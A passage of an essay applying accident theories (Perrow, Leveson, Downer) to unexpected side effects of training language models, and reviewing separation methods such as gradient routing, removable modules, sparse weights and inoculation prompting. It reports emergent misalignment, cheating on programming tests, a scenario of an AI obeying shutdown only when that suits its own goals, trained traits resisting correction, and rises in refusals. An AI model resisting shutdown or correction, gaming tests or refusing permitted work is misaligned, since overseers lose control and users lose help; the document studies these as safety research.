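2. Pair them at random and train all four versions of the model, replacing any missing dataset with neutral text so that every version gets the same amount of training.
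3. Measure many behaviors, including ones that neither dataset concerns, on a scale chosen beforehand.
4. Train the apparent hits again from new random numbers.

The methods of Ye and colleagues would make this practical, because their datasets have only about 150 examples each and they fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion weights. Their search also discards candidates that fail to produce the intended side effect alone, and these would be good to test in pairs.

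The last step is essential because testing 3,000 pairs for 50 behaviors means 150,000 comparisons, and a test that gives a false alarm once in 1,000 times would produce about 150 false alarms. If one pair in 1,000 has a real interaction, 3,000 random pairs have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Finding none would suggest a lower rate, but that rate might still be too high, because an update that combines 50 changes contains 1,225 pairs. At a rate of one in 1,000, each such update would have about one interaction.

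## Can there be a normal accident if no part has failed?

Hahm and colleagues came closest to producing a normal accident inside a network, because their two rounds of training led to misbehavior that neither round caused alone. But Perrow defines a system accident as an interaction of *failures*, and it is hard to say what failed in that experiment. Training changed the weights as its formula required, and the software did the arithmetic correctly.

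A part fails when it doesn't do what someone intended it to do. The relief valve at Three Mile Island stayed open when it should have closed, and engineers could call this a failure because they had specified what the valve should do. Nobody specified what value a given weight in a language model should have, or what any of the model's features should do, so neither can fail in this sense. Perrow's theory explains normal accidents as the result of interacting failures, which makes this the most serious objection to applying it to a network.

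Perrow's definition of an accident also requires damage to the system. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that by this definition, hundreds of people could die without an accident if the system stayed intact. Similarly, a chatbot isn't damaged when it talks somebody into a dangerous act. Counting any unacceptable loss as an accident, as safety engineers do, easily fixes this problem, but the lack of failures is harder to resolve.

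### Broken parts and wrong designs

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) distinguish two ways a product can malfunction. It *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of its type. For example, a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth usually works, but not when the gap lines up with the flywheel. A product *misfunctions* if it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect. One film camera took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer.

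Dysfunction is judged against normal examples of the same product, whereas misfunction can affect a whole product line. One gas oven tended to scorch the floor because it was built without an adequate heat shield. No shield had failed, but other ovens showed that the damage was avoidable. By the same reasoning, the exhaust from an ordinary car is not a misfunction until comparable cars without exhaust are available.

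Every copy of a program contains the same instructions, so no copy can do its job worse than the normal copies do. Suppose a programmer wants to multiply two numbers but types a plus sign by mistake. Every copy of the program will then add the numbers correctly. If one copy behaves differently, the cause is in the hardware, such as a scratched disc. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a copy of a program cannot malfunction, and that a program as a whole can misfunction only in a loose sense, when it has a side effect that a comparable program avoids. They trace such cases to errors in the design or the specification. In 2008, for example, every copy of an update to the game EVE Online ran as written, but the update used the same file name as the operating system's startup file, and thousands of computers would no longer start.

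Dewhurst, in *Mechanistic miscomputation*, similarly argues that a machine that works correctly in the physical sense cannot miscompute because of a programmer's error.

Copies of a network are identical too. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about cars, and it suggested robbing a bank. Every copy of that model would have had the same tendency, so no copy dysfunctioned. The model as a whole did misfunction, if its job was to answer questions, because it had a harmful side effect that gave people a reason not to use it, and the original GPT-4o showed that the effect was avoidable. But finding that the whole model misfunctioned does not identify a failed part inside it, and a system accident needs several failed parts.

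The suggestion is also hard to trace to a design error like the plus sign. People write an ordinary program's specification, method and code. A network's developer writes the training program, but nobody writes the method that the finished weights carry out. De Haas and Houkes (2025) object in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that even for ordinary software, the argument wrongly assumes that engineers have complete control over what a machine does. They hold that software can perform badly without any hardware failure or design error. This is debatable for ordinary code, where a fault that nobody can find may still be somebody's mistake, but it is more convincing for a trained network.

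### Does training give parts a job?

A heart can fail even though no engineer specified what it should do. Many philosophers explain this by saying that a heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection favored hearts for doing so. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a kind of artificial selection, so that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in lowering the loss. If this is right, parts of a network have functions and can fail to perform them.

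The comparison with biology is imperfect. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's list of three processes that can set a standard of success: natural selection, contribution to an organism's survival, and learning from feedback. Training most closely resembles the third. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) finds it unclear whether training includes the relevant kind of selection. Natural selection favors some individuals over others, whereas ordinary training adjusts a single set of weights without comparing it with other sets.

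If the reply works anyway, a researcher could measure the loss with and without a component. If the component lowers the loss on average, lowering the loss is its function, and it fails on any token where it raises the loss. For example, a component might lower the loss by 0.02 on 99 percent of tokens and raise it by 0.5 on the other 1 percent. Its average benefit is 0.99 × 0.02 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0148, so training would tend to keep it even though it fails on one token in a hundred.

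In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, about 205 components matter for a typical token. If each failed independently on 1 percent of tokens, an average of about two would fail per token, and 87 percent of tokens would involve at least one failure. The network would then have the background of small failures that Perrow's theory requires, like the installations Downer describes, which constantly run with minor faults.

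However, a component's measured contribution depends on the rest of the network, since other parts may compensate when a researcher removes it. A more serious problem is that a component can lower the loss and still be unsafe. The toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found probably helped to lower the loss on bad advice, so by that standard it worked. The training data provided no standard for answering questions about money, so the robbery suggestion was a side effect, like the heat from the camera.

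An investigator could call the feature's activity a success or a failure, depending on which stage of training sets the standard. If the standard is its earlier function, which was to help predict the words of morally questionable characters, the feature failed when it began to advise users. But fine-tuning may have given it a new function, and the same activity could then count as a success. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) illustrates how functions can change with the example of Play-Doh, which was a wallpaper cleaner until children began to play with it.

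The standard for failure is clearer where the developer has rewarded a particular behavior. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses a proposal by Coelho Mollo and Millière that later training can give a model functions that involve the outside world, although such functions are hard to find in training where the model only predicts missing words. By similar reasoning, safety training gives refusal a function. If the model then helps somebody build a weapon, its refusal has failed in a fairly ordinary sense. The parts of the model that produce a rewarded behavior have much vaguer functions than the behavior itself.

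### Failures outside the network

Another reply is that the failures are in the data, rewards and tests. Perrow counts designs and procedures as components, and *Unsafe at any AUC* includes data collection, choice of metrics, training and evaluation in the AI system. People use each of these for a purpose, so any of them can fail to serve it.

*Unsafe at any AUC* describes a machine learning model that helped decide which patients received extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their measure would cause it. The harm followed directly from that one choice of measure, so in Perrow's terms this looks like a component failure accident.

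The GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits Perrow's idea of a system accident better, because the rewards, the tests and the release decision all fell short together.

This reply preserves Perrow's theory by applying it to a different system. If the failures are in the data, rewards and tests, the accident happens to the development process, and the network is its product. The theory would then apply to an AI company much as it applies to a chemical plant, even if the network's internals were simple.

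After any bad outcome, somebody can say that the data must have been faulty or the tests inadequate. If that is enough to establish a failure, every accident includes one by definition. A developer can avoid this by recording, before training, what each dataset, reward and test should achieve. By that standard, some surprises contain no failure. For instance, the dataset of outdated bird names taught the models those names as intended, and the models' 19th-century answers were a side effect.

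### Unsafe interactions between working parts

Leveson and colleagues argue that an accident can happen without any part failing. Their main example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The spacecraft deployed its landing legs during its descent, and the movement produced brief false signals, which engineers knew about and considered normal. The software took these signals as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The legs, the software and the engines had all worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact.

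The pentagon network has the same kind of fault, because the ordinary signals of two features combine into a false reading of a third. Something similar can happen during development when engineers compress a model after unlearning, since each step can pass its own test while the two together bring back the removed knowledge.

Without the word "failures", Perrow's definition still keeps its most distinctive part, the unanticipated interaction. But he also uses failures to explain why accidents are inevitable, because something has to trigger them. In a network, ordinary inputs could trigger accidents. Each new text brings a new combination of features, and over enough conversations even a very rare harmful combination is likely to turn up. So a network can have something very like a normal accident without any failed part, though Perrow's definition does not cover it.

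Leveson and colleagues would go further and replace the theory with STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), an accident model that treats safety as a problem of control. It starts from *safety constraints*, conditions that a system must always meet. For example, the power must never be on while the door to a high-voltage source is open. A *controller*, which may be a person, a program or an institution, enforces the constraints by acting on the system. It receives feedback and relies on a *process model*, its picture of the system's current state. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, often because the process model is wrong, as when the lander's software treated the craft as being on the ground while it was still in the air.

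Controllers form a hierarchy that may extend from software to managers, regulators and legislators. Their control can weaken over years until a small deviation is enough to cause a disaster. Investigators therefore ask why each level failed to enforce its constraints, as well as which event came first.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the model to AI. They use its companion method for finding hazards, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which has four steps:

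1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe. It may be missing, unnecessary, badly timed or of the wrong duration.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

They study a simple arrangement in which people supervise a process that contains an AI. In one scenario, the AI has goals that its designers did not intend, and it obeys a shutdown command only when shutting down does not interfere with those goals. They also consider hazards caused by the AI processing information faster than its supervisors, and by AI developing faster than regulation. They stress that an AI can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard.

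But Barrett and colleagues cover only the period when a system is in use, and they do not try to solve alignment. Their explanation therefore starts with the AI's unwanted goals and leaves out how training produced them.

Their method also applies to development. If a company had accidentally trained the model that learned bad advice about cars, the constraint would be that training on one subject must not lead to dangerous advice on another. The company would be the controller, and its tests would provide the feedback.

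| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The company does not restore an earlier checkpoint |
| Unnecessary | It releases the model |
| Badly timed | It tests other subjects only after the release |
| Wrong duration | It keeps training after the model has begun to misbehave |

The company's process model is wrong because the company assumes that training on cars changes only answers about cars. If it tests only answers about cars, it will get no feedback to correct that assumption. This diagnosis is useful and leads directly to the remedy of testing other subjects before release. But it does not explain why training on bad advice about cars should affect answers about money.

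To explain that, an analyst would have to apply STAMP inside the network, where it is unclear what the controllers are. Refusal is the best candidate. It depends on some representation of whether a request is dangerous, which could serve as a process model, and it can prevent a harmful answer. But unlike a controller in a plant, which is normally separate from what it controls, refusal shares weights with the abilities it is supposed to restrain, so one round of fine-tuning can change both. Refusal also gets little feedback, because information moves only toward later layers within a forward pass.

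### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer starts from a different weakness in Perrow's theory, its assumption that engineers can, in principle, avoid component failure accidents by testing and inspecting carefully enough. Downer's counterexample is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On April 28, 1988, this Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when about 35 square meters of its fuselage tore away. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant had been swept out through the hole and 65 other people were injured.

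Boeing had designed the aircraft to survive a tear. Metal straps divided its skin into 10-by-10-inch panels. A crack that reached a strap would turn, and the skin would flap open in one place and let the pressure out safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Engineers knew that tiny cracks could form around the rivets, but they believed none could grow to 40 inches between inspections.

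In this aircraft, poor bonding had let salt water seep between the layers of the skin. The metal corroded, the rivets came under stress, and cracks formed all along a row of them. These cracks suddenly joined into a single crack longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not stop.

Boeing's engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurized section of fuselage, and the damage stayed within the limit. They also put half a fuselage through 150,000 cycles of pressure, twice the number planned for the aircraft's lifetime, without causing major cracks. But the fuselage they tested was new, well bonded and in a dry laboratory, whereas Aloha's aircraft dated from 1969 and had made many short flights in salty air. Boeing had based both the design and the tests on the belief that the number of pressure cycles was what mattered, so the tests could not show that this belief was wrong.

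Downer calls this an *epistemic accident*, one that happens because a well-founded belief turns out to be false. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) also classes the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as at least partly epistemic. The plant's flood defenses performed as designed, but both the design and the models regulators used to check it assumed too small a tsunami.

How reasonable the beliefs were is open to dispute. American investigators blamed Aloha's maintenance program, but the airline replied that it had followed all the rules. The industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that caused cracks in the skin. Downer concedes that seismologists may have known better about tsunamis by 2011, which weakens Fukushima as an example. The category doesn't sharply separate honest mistakes from careless ones.

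Downer compares the two kinds of accident on five points:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone foresee it? | No | No |
| Where is it more likely? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
| Will the same accident recur? | Probably not | Probably, until engineers find the cause |
| Does it challenge design assumptions? | Rarely | Yes |
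| Do engineers learn much from it? | No | Yes |

The British Comet airliner is an example of an accident that recurred. One Comet crashed into the sea in 1954, and investigators could not establish the cause. Four months later, another broke up for the same reason: its square windows concentrated stress at their corners.

### Which pattern do networks follow?

Accidents from unwanted generalization look mostly epistemic. Narrow training on any of many subjects has produced broad misalignment, in models from different companies. The technology is new, and the finding undermined the assumption that narrow training has narrow effects. Developers also learned from it what to watch for and how to undo most of the damage.

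But recurrence is weaker evidence for a network than for an aircraft. A coincidence of faults in a plant ends when workers repair the valves, while an interaction inside a network remains in the weights. The pentagon network and every copy of it will repeat the misreading whenever the same two features appear together. So even the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind will recur within one model.

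Comparing separately trained models is more informative. If a failure depends on how one model happens to arrange its features, another model may well not have it. A failure that appears in many models more likely comes from something general about training. But these models are not fully independent, because they learn from much of the same text and may pick up the same bad characters.

The experiment by Hahm and colleagues fits neither column of Downer's table. The misbehavior required two changes, as in a normal accident, but it also appeared in two different models and with all three characters, so an interaction in a network can be systematic. Downer would expect an accident that recurs to have a single cause. He argues, for instance, that the DC-10 airliner's cargo door accidents, which Perrow counted as normal accidents, came from a single point of failure.

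It is also uncertain whether the developers' belief was ever reasonable. Machine learning engineers already had the slogan that changing anything changes everything, so they had grounds to expect side effects, though not to expect that the model would advise someone to rob a bank. Even if the belief was reasonable at first, it would not excuse later accidents. Downer says that if regulators repeated a mistake they had already learned about, the disaster would not be an epistemic accident. A company that now fine-tunes a model on flawed data and tests it on only one subject is ignoring a known danger.

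### Where the theories differ

| Theory | What it explains best | What it leaves unexplained | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrow | Why testing each change alone can miss a failure | Harm from one change that worked as intended | Parts that can fail |
| Leveson | How a company came to release a harmful model | Why training on one subject affects another | Controllers separate from what they control |
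| Downer | Why careful tests missed a fault that many models share | Which behavior will change next | A false belief that somebody had good reason to hold |

Downer's theory assumes the least about the network, because the belief it requires is the developer's. This makes the theory easy to apply, but the network's structure hardly matters. If two networks are equally novel, the theory gives no reason to think one is more dangerous, even if its features overlap far more.

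Perrow's and Downer's theories also suggest different answers about how much one surprise helps people predict the next, and researchers could test this. In the study by Ye and colleagues, the researchers who guessed the side effects of datasets were right 63 percent of the time. One could show such researchers several hundred of these datasets with their effects, then test them on new ones. If their accuracy rose to, say, 85 percent, the surprises would have general causes that people can learn, as in epistemic accidents. If it stayed near 63 percent, each surprise would be more like a normal accident, from which engineers learn little about the next one.

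## What would the theory tell a developer to change?

A developer who cannot predict the next surprise can still change the system so that surprises are rarer or do less harm. Perrow proposed abandoning, scaling back or redesigning the most dangerous systems. In *Accidents, Normal*, he doubts that better management could replace redesign. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from the top, but complexity requires decisions by the operators closest to the process, and an organization can hardly provide both.

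Redesign usually makes a system less efficient. Perrow reports that Canada's reactors are said to be more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. The American industry started from a small naval reactor and, in his view, enlarged it to an unsafe size to make power more cheaply.

Two of Perrow's options, scaling a system back and making it less complex, can conflict inside a network. A developer could scale back by training a smaller network, but it would have less room for its features, so they would overlap more. The network would be less capable but more complex in Perrow's sense. Restricting what the original network can access, such as payments or other software, limits the damage it can do without making its features overlap more.

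### Safeguards on shared weights

Perrow also warned against relying on added safeguards. Backups and alarms are additional parts, and unexpected interactions can defeat them. The misleading light at Three Mile Island and the zirconium that came loose in the Fermi reactor were both safety measures. Perrow cited the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that backups may do more harm than good.

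Dulac and colleagues accept this but think Perrow was too pessimistic, because backups were the only engineering remedy he considered. They rank backups and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Removing the hazard, simplifying the design or decoupling its parts is usually better. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors with limited handoffs between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. Engineers can also limit the harm from accidents whose causes they didn't foresee, as they do by putting lifeboats on ships.

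Perrow's warning about safeguards applies especially to a model, because a safeguard there is often one more training objective on the same weights. Twenty trained behaviors form 190 pairs in which one behavior might affect the other, and adding a safeguard as the twenty-first creates 20 more.

Shared weights also make backup safeguards less useful. Suppose two safeguards each miss one dangerous request in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same request one time in 10,000. But if half of the first safeguard's misses come from a fault in shared weights that also disables the second, both miss about one request in 200.

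A separate model that screens requests removes this connection because it has its own weights. However, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that refusals and screening both leave the dangerous ability inside the model, where a determined user may still reach it. Dulac and colleagues prefer to remove the hazard, which here would mean taking the ability out.

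### Choosing where a network learns

The simplest way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is to filter it from the training data. But a developer who wants to offer virology knowledge only to vetted laboratories then has to train two models, and a filtered model still learns from any dangerous text the filter misses.

*Gradient routing*, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, instead controls which parts of a network learn from which examples. A later version by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, is the easiest to follow. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology:

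1. Reserve a few parts of every block for biology, in this case one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons.
2. On articles labeled as biology, run the whole network and compute all the gradients, but update only the reserved weights.
3. On a tenth of the other articles, switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. On the remaining articles, train normally.
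5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

The biology articles still produce gradients for the shared weights, but training discards them. Deleting the reserved weights then removes most of what the articles taught. At any given level of general ability, the finished model predicted biology text worse than models trained on filtered data. It needed about 5 percent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. When Shilov and colleagues tried to teach the biology back, it took 350 training steps, the same as for a strictly filtered model. A model that had "unlearned" biology after training recovered it in 50 steps.

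The method also works when some labels are missing, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Once the reserved weights predict biology well, an unlabeled biology article leaves little error for the other weights to correct. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The training data included 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish, but after the deletion the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent as many.

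Deleting part of a model can do a lot of damage to abilities it was meant to keep. When Cloud and colleagues confined virology to part of a model with 700 million weights and deleted that part, the loss rose by 1.69 on biology text related to weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The biology text was affected more than the web text only after a short repair by fine-tuning. Even after they retrained the model on two of the dangerous texts, its loss was 0.18 above the original on those texts and 0.03 above it on web text.

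These experiments separate what a model knows, but a developer may care more about how it behaves. The best evidence that gradient routing can separate behaviors comes from a toy world of 25 squares, where Cloud and colleagues trained a network to walk to a diamond and avoid a ghost. Most episodes had no label showing which of the two the network had reached. When there was a label, training updated only the part of the network reserved for diamonds or the part reserved for ghosts. With labels for 5 percent of episodes, the diamond part alone worked about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. Under ordinary rewards, the network learned to avoid ghosts when the label was visible and to walk to nearby ones when it wasn't. Gradient routing avoided this failure, but nobody knows whether a language model's honest and deceptive behavior would separate as neatly.

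### Modules that come out

Roland and colleagues turned the reserved weights into removable modules and tested them at larger sizes. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward layer. In the main experiment, a model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Training on virology text always updated the virology module, but updated the shared weights only half the time. On a fifth of the general text, they also switched on a random module so that the model would work with or without it.

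Each score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same performance. In a preliminary test on children's stories, the model scored 0.99 on a topic whose module was in place and 0.61 on a topic whose module had been removed. A model never trained on stories about the second topic scored 0.65 on it. Removing a module therefore had about the same effect as never training on the topic, which still leaves whatever the model can do on that topic from general knowledge.

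One training run with four modules provides 16 combinations, each of which would otherwise need its own filtered model. GRAM performed nearly as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. With half the labels missing, it did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on the removed subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering, where lower is better.

The main alternative was LoRA, which freezes a finished model and trains a small *adapter*, a set of additional weights, for each subject. A single adapter worked about as well as a single module. When the researchers switched on all four adapters together, performance fell in every category. The four modules worked together without loss, even though training had never combined them. Adapters that are harmless separately can interfere with each other when combined, and a different design largely avoids this. Roland and colleagues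 don't yet have a clear explanation for the difference.

Modules separate subjects, so a virology module does nothing to prevent flattery or lying. Roland and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Their test of relearning used only about half a million tokens, and a better-equipped attacker would recover more. They caution that larger models still do better on the removed subjects than smaller ones, although they fall further behind an ordinary model of their own size. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will.

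### Cutting most of the connections

Another approach simplifies the whole network without first deciding what belongs where. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained OpenAI models on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. The circuits that performed 20 simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

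One circuit decides whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The researchers could describe all nine of its connections, but its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even this very clean circuit is not isolated. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models, but notes that one weight can belong to many circuits.

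Sparse weights therefore separate computations rather than behaviors. Their main benefit is that they let people foresee interactions. Gao and colleagues found that one model measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They inferred that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause an error, and it did. Such lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Making the error foreseeable is the change from complex to linear interactions that Perrow asked for, although the fault remained.

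Sparse models have much greater drawbacks than gradient routing. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one on a narrow but important task, such as refusal. This might reveal dangerous connections in the ordinary model but would not loosen them.

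### Changing what an example teaches

*Inoculation prompting* changes how the training data is framed and leaves the network's structure alone. If the examples contain a bad habit, the developer adds an instruction asking for that habit, trains the model on the examples with the instruction included, and then uses the model without the instruction.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the finished model answered in English and still often used capitals. They then trained models on three kinds of data that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code and a list of odd but harmless tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated the broad misalignment,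 and the models still learned the narrow task. For insecure code, a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention any flaw did not help.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad habit less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. This could work because, in the gradient relation, spillover is proportional to the error signal. With the usual loss, the error signal for a two-way choice is the probability of the trained answer minus 1. If a model would give flawed code 1 percent of the time, the error signal is −0.99. If the instruction raises this to 90 percent, the error signal is only −0.10, and the first training step causes about a tenth as much spillover, provided the gradients overlap as much as before. The same reasoning would explain why insecure code presented as educational did so little harm in Betley and colleagues' experiments.

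In a separate study, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) got similar results for cheating on programming tests, flattery, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and rude replies. In one experiment, every training example contained code that cheated by passing only the visible test. A model trained with an instruction to write such code cheated less and solved more problems than one trained without it. Two of the four instructions tested even made the model better than it was before training.

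An instruction generally works better the more strongly it brings out the bad habit in the untrained model. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues checked, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90. Developers can use this to choose instructions with little effort, but not reliably. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made an instruction against flattery much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in its misalignment experiments, the instructions often failed to bring out the bad behavior at all, possibly because the untrained model refused.

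Of these methods, inoculation comes closest to separating behaviors in a language model, but the behaviors still share all their weights, so it sends a smaller disturbance through the same connections. It can also leave a hidden fault. After inoculation, Tan and colleagues could still produce broad misalignment with the prompt "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training. A user might innocently write something similar.

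### When spillover is the remedy

Developers rely on some spillover even as they try to prevent other kinds, because they can't train a model on every situation it will meet. They teach good conduct in some conversations and count on it to spread to the rest, as it did when Anthropic trained Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model turn them into difficult conversations in 12 fields, including medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. They replaced 5 percent of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one given the same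 amount of training on ordinary data alone.

| Content of the 5 percent | Tests | Result against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| All fields, rewarded for good conduct | 53 tests by others or for other purposes | Better on 44, by 9.1 points on average over all 53 |
| Health only, rewarded for good conduct | 19 tests unrelated to health | Better on 17, by 11.3 points on average over all 19 |
| All fields, rewarded for general helpfulness | 10 representative tests | No significant improvement |

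The second row is the strongest evidence of spillover. Training the model to be careful and honest about health made it less likely to cheat on impossible programming tasks, and its score for good conduct on those tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In the last row, the same conversations with a different reward had no such effect, so the conversations alone did not cause the improvement.

Some of the improvement came from caution. The model trained on all fields refused or partly refused 24 percent of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13 percent for the ordinary one, and refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But when the researchers kept only questions both models had answered, the model trained on all fields still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It got significantly worse on three of the 53 tests, so some of the spillover was unwanted.

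Good conduct also seemed harder to dislodge. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model's score on general questions about its values fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the other model in this test. The other model had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. If the effect is real, it has a drawback in Perrow's terms, because conduct that resists bad training may also resist correction. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that undesirable traits could become locked in by the same means. A developer who discovered a mistake in the rewards would then have less slack to correct it.

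### Which behaviors should share weights?

Perrow's theory counts coupling as a hazard, but here it is also the means of making a model safe. The gradient relation rules out the simplest way to reconcile the two, which is to let good lessons share weights and keep bad ones apart. If honesty about health and honesty about code depend on the same weights in the same way, the same overlap that makes a model more honest about code when it is trained to be honest about health also makes it lie about code when it is trained to lie about health.

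Developers can, however, choose which data may change the shared weights. In the simple model from the section on training, the output on each topic is one shared weight plus one weight for that topic. Let 1 stand for good conduct and −1 for bad conduct. A developer first trains good conduct on nine topics and then, by mistake, bad conduct on a tenth:

| Stage | The nine topics | The tenth topic | Untrained topics |
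|---|---|---|---|
| After the good training | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After the bad training, with all weights free to change | 0.05 | −1 | −0.05 |
| After the bad training, with the shared weight frozen | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |

One bad topic undoes nearly everything when the shared weight is free to change. Freezing that weight confines the damage to the tenth topic, though that topic is just as bad. This suggests letting carefully checked examples of good conduct change the weights that all topics use, while letting dangerous knowledge and unchecked data change only parts that the developer can remove. Perrow and the OpenAI researchers could both accept that division. GRAM already has a setting for how often a subject's text may change the shared weights, though nobody has reported using it to protect conduct.

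The division is harder to make in a real network. In the simple model, the weight for the tenth topic affects only that topic, but an adapter or module affects every conversation in which it is switched on. A bad habit in a coding module could appear in any answer to a programmer. The developer would also need to switch the module on only for suitable requests, and that decision could be wrong.

The developer also has to decide which data should be allowed to change the shared weights. The wrong answers about cars would be easy to exclude, but OpenAI thought user ratings were a helpful signal until the April 2025 update. If the developer is too strict, useful corrections stay local, as they did in Anthropic's training on imitation dilemmas.

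Knowledge and conduct may also be hard to separate. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of what a person would need to make a biological weapon, so any method of removing the dangerous knowledge may also damage the useful knowledge. A model that knows no virology might also be worse at recognizing a dangerous question about it, for example when a user pastes in the missing information.

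Most results on separation concern removing something from a model. In the discussion of *Selective modularity*, a research agenda based on gradient routing, one reader asked how the approach could make models better at doing good where it is hard to work out what is good. Deleting a module cannot teach a model to do this. The model would have to learn it from cases that people can judge and generalize to cases they can't.
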